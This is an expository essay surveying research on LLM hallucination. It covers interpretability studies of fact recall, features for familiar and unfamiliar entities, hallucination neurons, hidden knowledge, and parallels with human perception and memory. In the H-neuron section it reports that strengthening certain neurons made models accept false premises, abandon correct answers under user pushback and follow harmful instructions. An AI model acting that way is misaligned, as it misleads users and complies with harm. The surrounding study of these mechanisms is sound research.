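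A more useful question is how much of the answer came from the weights and how much from chance. With "Paris", the weights determine nearly everything and chance supplies 0.07 bits. With the birthday, the weights determine that the answer is a date, and chance supplies about 8.5 bits to choose which one. Both answers are reconstructions, but only the birthday comes mostly from chance. This measure doesn't detect every falsehood, because a model can assign a popular myth, or one of the false claims in Guo and Li's theorem, as high a probability as it assigns "Paris".

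The JPEG comparison also misleads about the kind of error to expect. A heavily compressed photograph is slightly wrong almost everywhere, whereas a model can get the capital of France exactly right and a birthday completely wrong. Even a date that is one day off is a wrong date rather than a blurry version of the right one. The photocopier Chiang describes is a better comparison than the JPEG in his title, because it copied most of the floor plan correctly but replaced two labels with a sharp, wrong one.

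A compressor that finds a rule can produce correct details that weren't in its data, which an image file can't do. Chiang himself points out that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic, which also give the answers to new sums. He argued that GPT-3 hadn't done this, because it got only about 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models do such sums reliably. When a model correctly adds two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, its answer isn't a blurry copy of a sum in that text.

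Web pages contradict one another, so the training text contains no single version of the facts. A perfect copy of the web would preserve every error in it, so a model can state a falsehood without having lost any information. A model can also lose the wording of every page about Paris and still correctly name it as the capital of France. Fidelity to the training text is therefore different from factual accuracy, although the two are related where the text is accurate.

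Chiang proposed that his analogy would stop applying once models could write text good enough to train new models. Developers now routinely use such text for training. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V4 model to imitate the output of its own specialist models. Repeated copying would normally lose detail, but the specialists had also learned from rewards, which can add information missing from the original text.

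## What happens inside a model when it is right and when it is wrong

A model samples "Paris" and "14 March" in the same way, but the computation that produces their probabilities might differ. Researchers can check this because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every number it computes and change some of them to see how the output changes.

### How a model recalls a fact

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. Within each layer, attention first adds information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, made up of thousands of simple units called neurons, updates each token's hidden state separately. The last token's hidden state in the top layer determines the score of each possible next token.

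Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe how facts pass through these layers, drawing on experiments by Mor Geva and colleagues. For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model typically goes through three steps:

1. Early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states of the tokens in his name.
2. In the middle layers, attention passes this information to the last token, "of".
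3. Upper layers extract the attribute that fits the sentence, which gives "Honolulu" a high probability.

If the training text never mentions Mirela Tosk, the first step adds little, but the rest of the prompt still makes it clear that a date should come next.

Researchers study these steps with three main tools. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from hidden states, such as whether an answer is correct. Researchers often report its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. A high score shows the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

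A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state *x* into parts that are easier to interpret:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each *d* is a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder learns from many hidden states. Each *a* is the strength of one direction in this hidden state, and *b* is a constant. There are thousands of directions, but training penalises every strength above zero, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a direction by reading the passages where it is active, using labels such as "basketball" or "unfamiliar name". They call the labelled directions features.

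Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by intervening on it. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the hidden state x, which gives x + αd, where α sets the strength. They can also overwrite a hidden state or block attention between two tokens. If the output changes as they predicted, the part they altered probably helps cause that output.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

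In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

The researchers found one feature that was active almost only on known entities and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. The first responded to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the second to the invented player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features worked for all four types of entity, so they seem to represent familiarity in general.

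Steering with the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter assistant decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer represent this feature greatly reduced its refusals. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

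The "unknown" feature also interfered with recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it, later layers attended less to the entity's name, even for familiar entities, so the second step of recall carried less information forward. This is direct evidence that a model computes its answers about familiar and unfamiliar names differently.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the assistant. The model apparently learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names during pretraining, and post-training then linked that distinction to refusal.

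In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built a partial copy of the model from 30 million features and traced which features strengthened or weakened others. They asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. Without the chat format, the model worked like a base model and wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. In the chat format, it wrote that it was sorry but couldn't find a record of him.

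According to an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, the chat format activates "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, strengthens these features. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, such as chess.

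The same thing can happen without any intervention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, whose post made the all-output view famous, the model named a well-known paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined. The model recognised Karpathy's name but had no paper of his to offer, and some "known answer" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

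This mechanism partly answers Scott Logic's argument that language models' falsehoods aren't abnormal. In that essay, a falsehood counts as abnormal only if an unusual condition explains it and a mechanism normally prevents it. In this assistant, the "can't answer" features normally prevent guesses, and they failed here because the name was familiar. A base model doesn't prevent guesses by default, so the essay's comparison with dice still fits the answers it invents about unfamiliar names.

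However, the mechanism responds to familiarity, and no feature in this account compares an answer with the facts. The "known answer" features suppress refusal for both Jordan and Karpathy, though only the answer about Jordan is right.

The account is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features much more than they normally vary, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases.

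Some assistants decline by default, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, attempts an answer by default. All 147 of its refusals in the experiment concerned matters more recent than its training text. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features had some features for refusal but none that marked fabrication. In this model, a fabrication seems to be an ordinary attempt to answer without the necessary fact. The paper suggests that post-training determines which behaviour is the default.

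### Errors that resemble recall

Errors about familiar subjects are the strongest evidence that the same process can produce both right and wrong answers. Training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, this association helps a model correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", but it can also lead the model to say that he was born there.

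They gave 12,293 factual prompts to each of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. Associated hallucinations rely on what the model has stored about the subject, like the wrong birthplace for Obama. Unassociated hallucinations make little use of the subject, like a birthday for Mirela Tosk. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B, using monthly Wikipedia page views to measure a subject's popularity.

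| | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers on the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers on the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC for telling them from correct answers | – | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Refused after training to refuse that kind | – | 33% | 82% |

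The AUROC ranges cover five detectors. Three were probes on different parts of the model, one used the answer's probability, and one used the subject's popularity. All five easily separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers but did much worse on associated ones, where the answer's probability scored 0.49, no better than chance. The model's distributions were sharply peaked for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, so a wrong birthplace for Obama is harder to detect from them than an invented birthday. Guo and Li's theorem, in which some falsehoods get the same score as truths, allows for such errors.

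Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained one version on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers to preserve. It refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Another version, trained to refuse associated hallucinations, refused only 33% of new ones. The associated hallucinations evidently had too little in common for the model to learn when to refuse.

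These results depend on how the researchers sorted the errors. They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. They labelled an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" if it was not. This sorting guarantees that the two kinds of error differ in how much they depend on attention to the subject, so the finding that correct answers and associated hallucinations both depend on it proves little.

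Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and checked other parts of the process. They corrupted the hidden states of the subject's name and, separately, those of the last token. Each change affected correct answers and associated hallucinations to a similar degree, and unassociated hallucinations much less. They also compared the last token's hidden states across different prompts. By layer 25, the average similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, because each hidden state contained information specific to its subject. For unassociated hallucinations it was still about 0.5, which suggests that the wording of the prompt had more influence than the person it named.

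These checks support the view that associated hallucinations use the same mechanisms as recall, but they don't show that the computation is identical. The labelling selected the errors that depended most on the subject, so those errors were likely to resemble correct recall in other ways too. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 is also well above chance, so the hidden states contain some sign of the error.

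The probe on the subject's name was also at a disadvantage. These models compute a token's hidden state only from that token and the ones before it, so the hidden states for the name are the same in "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and "Barack Obama studied in the city of". A probe that reads only those states can detect that the model has information about Obama, but not whether the model will use the right part of it.

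*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes two ways that hidden states come to carry signs of truthfulness. One depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, much as it does in recall, and the other depends on evidence in the generated answer. A detector may therefore find signs of truthfulness in the answer even when it finds few in the question.

### The dispute over hallucination neurons

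If false answers had their own internal signature, it might show up in particular neurons. In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict whether it was hallucinating. They asked six models each trivia question ten times, and for each model collected 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier on how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer. A penalty set most neurons' weights in the classifier to zero, and they called the neurons that still counted towards a prediction of hallucination "H-neurons".

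For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier was right 83% of the time on new trivia questions and 97% of the time on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. Classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons scored 68% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The selected neurons clearly helped, but much of the signal was available elsewhere in the network. The method failed in one case, scoring only 43% for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about nonexistent things.

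Gao and colleagues then strengthened or weakened these neurons. Strengthening them generally made the models more compliant, and so more likely to accept the false premise that cats have feathers, give up a correct answer when the user objected, or follow a harmful instruction. They concluded that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply rather than factual errors as such. Classifiers trained on the assistants also worked on their base models, so the pattern seems to originate in pretraining.

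In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Detection still worked. On Gemma 3 4B, AUROC ranged from 0.63 for general questions from the web to 0.97 for biomedical questions, with trivia in between. But no neuron was selected for both biomedical and web questions.

Different neurons can carry the same signal. In checks on Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked others that the method had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps. A classifier trained on trivia also scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, so errors in the two subjects must have something in common.

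The evidence that these neurons cause hallucinations is weaker. If they caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy, but when Cavus and colleagues did this, accuracy on trivia fell from 0.496 to 0.472. They take the drop as confirmation that the neurons affect the output. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 0.482, so more than half the drop was not specific to the selected ones. They also didn't test whether switching off the neurons had damaged the model's abilities in general.

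Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, had tested a wider range of subjects that April, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate classifiers for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but 0.563 on other subjects. Transfer was best between law and science, at around 0.7. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement, which means it usually gave right answers a higher hallucination score than wrong ones. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

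Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but several of their tests have little to do with recalling facts. In the finance test, the model judges whether a sentence sounds positive or negative, and in the code test, it judges whether a program has a security flaw. Few people would call a misjudgement on either test a hallucination. The results are good evidence against a single signature for every kind of error, but they don't settle whether invented facts share one. The transfer between trivia and biomedical questions in the September study suggests that they partly do.

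Even factual errors can differ from one another inside the model. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (July 2026), Sun, Lu and colleagues grouped the features of Gemma 2 into 270 clusters and labelled each by the kind of text that activated it. They then compared true and false answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, whose questions are direct and factual.

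On TruthfulQA, a cluster labelled "Binary Fact-Check" was more active for true answers, while clusters for retrieving facts about countries and celebrities were more active for false ones. On NQ-Open, the country cluster was more active for true answers. Retrieving an association can therefore help with a plain question but hurt with a misleading one, such as whether people use only 10% of their brains, where the association is a popular but false claim.

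The labels need some caution, because a cluster called "Fact-Check" may respond to text about fact-checking rather than help the model check facts. But Sun and colleagues raised accuracy by strengthening and weakening selected clusters, which suggests the clusters influence the answers. Across six tests, a detector that combined these patterns had an average AUROC of 0.68 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 0.84 on the 9-billion-parameter version.

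### Where the process is the same and where it differs

Whether a model uses the same process for right and wrong answers depends on how finely we describe that process. Every answer passes through the same layers and weights and ends in the same sampling step, so the all-output view is right that there is one process at this level of description.

Judging by the information that passes through those layers, the model uses at least two processes. In one, it draws on what it has stored about the subject. In the other, it has little to draw on and fills in something of the right type. A language model is like the person in the earlier example who half-remembers some answers and tosses a coin for others. In Cheang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3-8B, 84% of the wrong answers were unassociated, meaning that they came from the second process, so most of the model's errors differed noticeably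 from its correct answers even before it produced a token.

Both processes can produce true and false answers. A model can recall something about Obama and still get his birthplace wrong, and it can guess an unknown person's birthday correctly by chance. The wrong birthplace may have more in common internally with the correct answer "Paris" than with a guessed birthday such as "14 March". A lucky guess would presumably look like an unassociated hallucination inside the model, but the study counted every correct answer as recall, so it didn't test this.

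The processes vary even more at the level of individual features and neurons, because different topics and kinds of question activate different parts of the network. None of these studies found a component that is active for all false answers and inactive for all true ones.

This is a problem for defining hallucination by an internal signature, but not for the failure view, which compares the output with a standard outside the model. It also supports the all-output view less than it might seem to. When a true answer and a false one share a process, that process is recall, which depends on the training text about the subject. The similarity makes the false answer hard to detect, but the true answer is still recalled rather than guessed.

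Most of this evidence comes from small models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The exceptions are Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, and the larger models in the H-neuron study, which had up to 70 billion. All of these models are well behind today's leading systems. Most of the experiments also used short factual questions, which the models answered without searching the web or reasoning through the problem first. A model that writes out its reasoning can retrieve a fact in one sentence and check it in the next, and these experiments didn't examine how that affects what happens inside the model.

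Similar hidden states also don't show that a model lacks the right answer. A model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace may have stored "Honolulu" as well. In some experiments, models ranked the right answer first but never gave it.

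## Wrong answers from models that hold the right one

To show that an answer contradicts what the model knows, researchers need evidence of that knowledge besides the answer itself. Some ask the same question again, often in different words, and see whether the right answer appears. Others check whether the model scores the right answer above the wrong ones in a list of possible answers. In this research, "knowing" a fact means only passing a test of this kind.

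### Errors despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated wrong answers a model gives when it lacks the information from those it gives despite having it. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters thousands of short factual questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions collections. Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling. A question counted as known if all six answers were right and unknown if all six were wrong. They left out questions with mixed results.

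They then asked the known questions again with four new kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of known questions that the models now got wrong.

| New prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A request in the voice of an invented persona | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| A story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass | 4–6% | 9–14% |
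| Three other questions with wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Llama 3.1, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses. The instruction may not have caused the change, because the new prompt also contained one worked example instead of three.

Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, but at most 3.2% of those on unknown ones. In the follow-up paper *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) steered the models' hidden states towards those typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Steering supplies no facts about the question, so a correction suggests that the model already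 had the information. *HACK* also found that the models gave 9% to 43% of their wrong answers to known questions with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. Many of these errors were therefore not close calls between two answers.

This division doesn't match the one between associated and unassociated hallucinations, since a model can draw on plenty of stored information about Obama without having stored his birthplace.

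### Right answers that never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it would write the answer, or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe of the model's hidden states, which the researchers trained on other questions. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average K than any external score.

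One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 scored six candidate answers as follows.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
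| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer to the list if it hadn't come up. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

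In the most surprising cases, none of the 1,000 samples was right and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked that answer above every wrong one. This happened on 7.2% of questions. Some of these rankings may be luck, since a random ordering of one right and nine wrong answers puts the right one first 10% of the time.

The failure to produce known answers also limits the gains from better selection. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right, and choosing the sample that the probe scored highest got 23.7%. If the samples had always included the right answer, the same method would have reached 32.0%.

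### Errors that disappear when the question changes

In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, proposed a test that needs no access to hidden states. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again using paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions and different sampling settings. They then label the error:

- It is a semantic illusion if any of the new answers is right. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often say "two", though they know it was Noah.
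- It is expressed uncertainty if no answer is right but at least one admits doubt. Kim and colleagues don't count this as hallucination.
- It is a confabulation if every answer is wrong and none admits doubt.

They applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with up to 30 paraphrases per question. The labels changed little after about ten paraphrases. The table shows how much the labels depended on whether the instructions included an invitation to say "I don't know".

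| Label | No invitation | Invitation to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, as we would expect if the model lacked the facts.

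However, a single right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. A model guessing among seven equally likely answers would do about as well, and in ten independent attempts it would have a 79% chance of being right at least once. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints in the wording but not lucky guesses. Luck may also explain part of the difference in correction rates, because a new guess is more likely to succeed on a question where earlier guesses have succeeded. The test can also miss knowledge, since another paraphrase might bring out an answer that the first 30 didn't, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

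### Stored facts in larger models

Large models also give wrong answers about facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if most of the model's answers to either task were right.

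The test for knowing a fact was much stricter. The model had to answer four questions correctly without the article, with two wordings in each direction. For example, it had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed the stricter test on roughly a quarter to a third of them. When they could reason before answering, the failure rate fell to 11–12%. By reasoning first, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

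A model fails the stricter test if it gets any of the four questions wrong, so these figures don't mean a quarter of its answers are false. The article's text could also help a model work out a fact it hadn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Even so, many of these models' errors came from failing to use information they had.

### Lapses and readings

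These results support the failure view by separating errors that the all-output view groups together. "Arctic fox" and "14 March" are both false, and the models generated both one token at a time. But the model that wrote "Arctic fox" had answered "polar bear" six times out of six, whereas no rewording would produce Mirela Tosk's birthday except by luck. It makes sense to call the first error a lapse and the second ignorance. The difference matters in practice because a better prompt can correct a lapse, but correcting ignorance requires supplying the missing information.

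The main objection is that none of these tests reads from a store of facts separate from the process that generates answers. The repeated answers, the probability of "True" and the probe's score all come from the same network processing some text. A critic can say that Llama gives "polar bear" a high probability after one prompt and "Arctic fox" a high probability after another, and that there is no reason to treat one distribution rather than the other as what the model really knows. The probe is even easier to challenge, because the researchers trained it to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the model may never use the information the probe detects.

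Different tests of whether a model knows an answer also give conflicting results. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six such tests on multiple-choice questions. One is to ask the model how confident it is, and another is to add "none of the above" to the options and check whether the model picks it. With Mistral 7B, these two tests agreed on 54% of academic questions but only 7% of questions about everyday situations.

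The 7% figure exaggerates the problem. Zhao and colleagues trace the low agreement between methods to large differences in how many questions each one rejected, and they found that some methods used unreasonably high or low confidence thresholds. If one method accepts nearly every question and another rejects nearly every one, they will hardly ever agree, whatever the model knows. But even a method based on the answer's probability gave a different result on a quarter of the academic questions when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options, which doesn't change the knowledge needed to answer.

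Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, question how much of a model's knowledge is hidden. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe of its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already gave 0.89, because "yes" led by less when the conclusion was invalid. Requiring a larger lead before accepting "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the hidden states.

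This doesn't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, which compares rankings, because moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is a more serious challenge. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier that saw only ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Probes may therefore partly detect what right answers look like, and Villuri and colleagues note that earlier work didn't compare probes with such a classifier.

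The objection shows that knowledge in these models comes in degrees and depends on the conditions, but a lapse can still be defined as a departure from what the model usually does. In the experiments of Simhi and colleagues, the models usually gave the right answer, so their errors count as lapses. For most semantic illusions, the model gets most paraphrases wrong, so "lapse" is a poor description even though the right answer sometimes appears. The 7.2% of cases in *Inside-Out* are harder still to call lapses, because the model never gave the right answer and the only evidence that it knew the answer comes from the probe.

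### Plain ignorance

If hallucination means contradicting information stored in the model, the invented birthday doesn't count, because the model has no birth date stored for Mirela Tosk that "14 March" could contradict. But an invented birthday is one of the most typical examples of hallucination, so the definition also has to cover assertions that go beyond the stored information. The earlier tally of claims about Tosk used this broader definition, which is why her invented brothers counted as a failure.

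The broader rule applies most clearly when the model presents its answer as knowledge. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a birthday only if it knew the date, so any date it gave implied that it knew. An assistant that answers an ordinary question without hedging arguably implies the same. A base model that completes the words "Mirela Tosk's birthday is" implies much less, because it might be continuing a novel.

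The two most detailed schemes both handle this case badly. *HACK* measures certainty from the model's probabilities and labels a low-certainty error made without knowledge "informed hedging". "14 March" would get that label because its probability is about 0.003, although the reader sees no hedge. Kim and colleagues look for doubt in the text, but they reclassify an error if the model admits doubt in any of the repeated attempts. A confident "14 March" would then no longer count as a hallucination because the model said "I don't know" when a different prompt invited it to.

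That admission could equally count against the original answer. The invitation turned most confabulations into expressions of uncertainty, which suggests that these models can often signal that they lack an answer. The features for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggest this. If a model can signal that it lacks an answer but states a date anyway, its answer conflicts with the information it has about the limits of its knowledge, even though it holds no correct birthday for the answer to contradict.

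## Perception and memory as construction in humans

Many psychologists and neuroscientists think the brain constructs what a person sees and remembers, but they still distinguish seeing from hallucinating and remembering from making things up. If a sentence counts as hallucination because a model constructed it instead of copying it from a record, then by the same reasoning human perception and memory may count as hallucination too.

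### Perception as controlled hallucination

The eyes alone don't settle what is in front of a person. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, for example. According to predictive processing, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, the brain copes by predicting its own sensory input. Higher levels of the visual system send predictions to lower levels, which send back the prediction error, meaning the part of the input that the prediction got wrong. The brain then revises its guess about the world to reduce the error. In a simple case, the revision works like this:

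new estimate = prediction + k × (input − prediction)

The number k lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the input is more reliable than the prediction. Suppose someone walking in fog expects a gate 10 metres ahead, but the light reaching their eyes suggests 14 metres. If k is 0.75, the new estimate is 13 metres. In thicker fog, k might be 0.25, which gives 11 metres. If k were 0, the estimate would stay at 10 metres wherever the gate was.

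In a 2017 talk, the neuroscientist Anil Seth called perception a "controlled hallucination". He reasoned that if hallucination is uncontrolled perception, then ordinary perception is a hallucination that sensory input constrains. Clark uses the phrase similarly, treating sensory input as feedback on what the brain expects.

Seth also said that we are all hallucinating all the time, and that we call our hallucinations reality when we agree about them. That sounds like Karpathy's description of language models. Perception can be controlled without agreement, though. Someone alone in the fog has nobody to agree with, but their estimate would still change if the gate were somewhere else. Calling perception a "controlled" hallucination therefore keeps the distinction between seeing and hallucinating, which "hallucination" alone would remove.

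Scientists still dispute predictive processing as a general theory of the brain, but expectations influence perception in familiar ways. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* gives the example of someone who eagerly awaits a visitor and keeps hearing knocks at the door.

### Memory as reconstruction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the classic case for constructive memory in *Remembering* (1932). He had people in Cambridge read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story about a young man who joins a war party, and then write it down from memory several times over days, months or years. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and many people dropped the ghosts or explained them away. Bartlett concluded that remembering is an "imaginative reconstruction" guided by what a person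 already knows and expects.

Bartlett mostly reported examples, but Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott measured how often such errors occur. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), they read lists of 12 words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", to students. Every word on a list was associated with one word that wasn't on it, in this case "sleep". When the students wrote down the words they remembered, they included the missing word 40% of the time. In a second experiment with 15-word lists, the rate rose to 55%. On a later recognition test, the students accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard.

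Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found that they varied widely in how often they misled people. The most effective ones misled at least 60%. These errors are therefore fairly predictable, unlike the scattered dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday.

The errors also depend on what people retain. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Schacter and colleagues reported in 1996 that patients with amnesia recognised fewer of the words on such lists and also falsely recognised fewer of the missing ones. Someone who had retained nothing would have no reason to say "sleep" rather than "piano". The error is more like a model naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace, where a real association leads to a wrong answer, than like a model inventing a birthday for Mirela Tosk.

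Schacter argues that these errors are side effects of a useful system. In *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory* (2007), he and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people imagine future events by recombining details of past ones. A memory that could only replay recordings would be less useful for this, but the ability to recombine details also makes it possible to combine them wrongly.

### How people tell imagination from reality

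*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why people can confuse imagination with reality. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door can imagine rotating it. The brain could do this in a separate imagination system, but that system would need its own copy of everything the person has learned about how objects look and move. Copying only the current image wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show how the sofa would look when turned. Reusing the perceptual system is more efficient, and brain scans suggest that people do this. But the brain then has to work out whether activity in that system comes from the world or from imagination.

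Imagined scenes leave memories too, and people can later mistake them for memories of real events. *Source Monitoring* (1993), by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, sets out the standard account. It argues that memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer the source from a memory's qualities. Memories of real events tend to include more sensory detail and more about the time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more about the mental effort of imagining. People can also consider whether a memory is plausible and fits with other things they know. One explanation of the word-list results is that people think of "sleep" while listening and later mistake that thought for something they heard.

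People make similar mistakes about what is in front of them. In 1910, the psychologist Mary Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures. People who discover that some of the images are real start looking for them, so Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, gave each participant only one trial with a real image.

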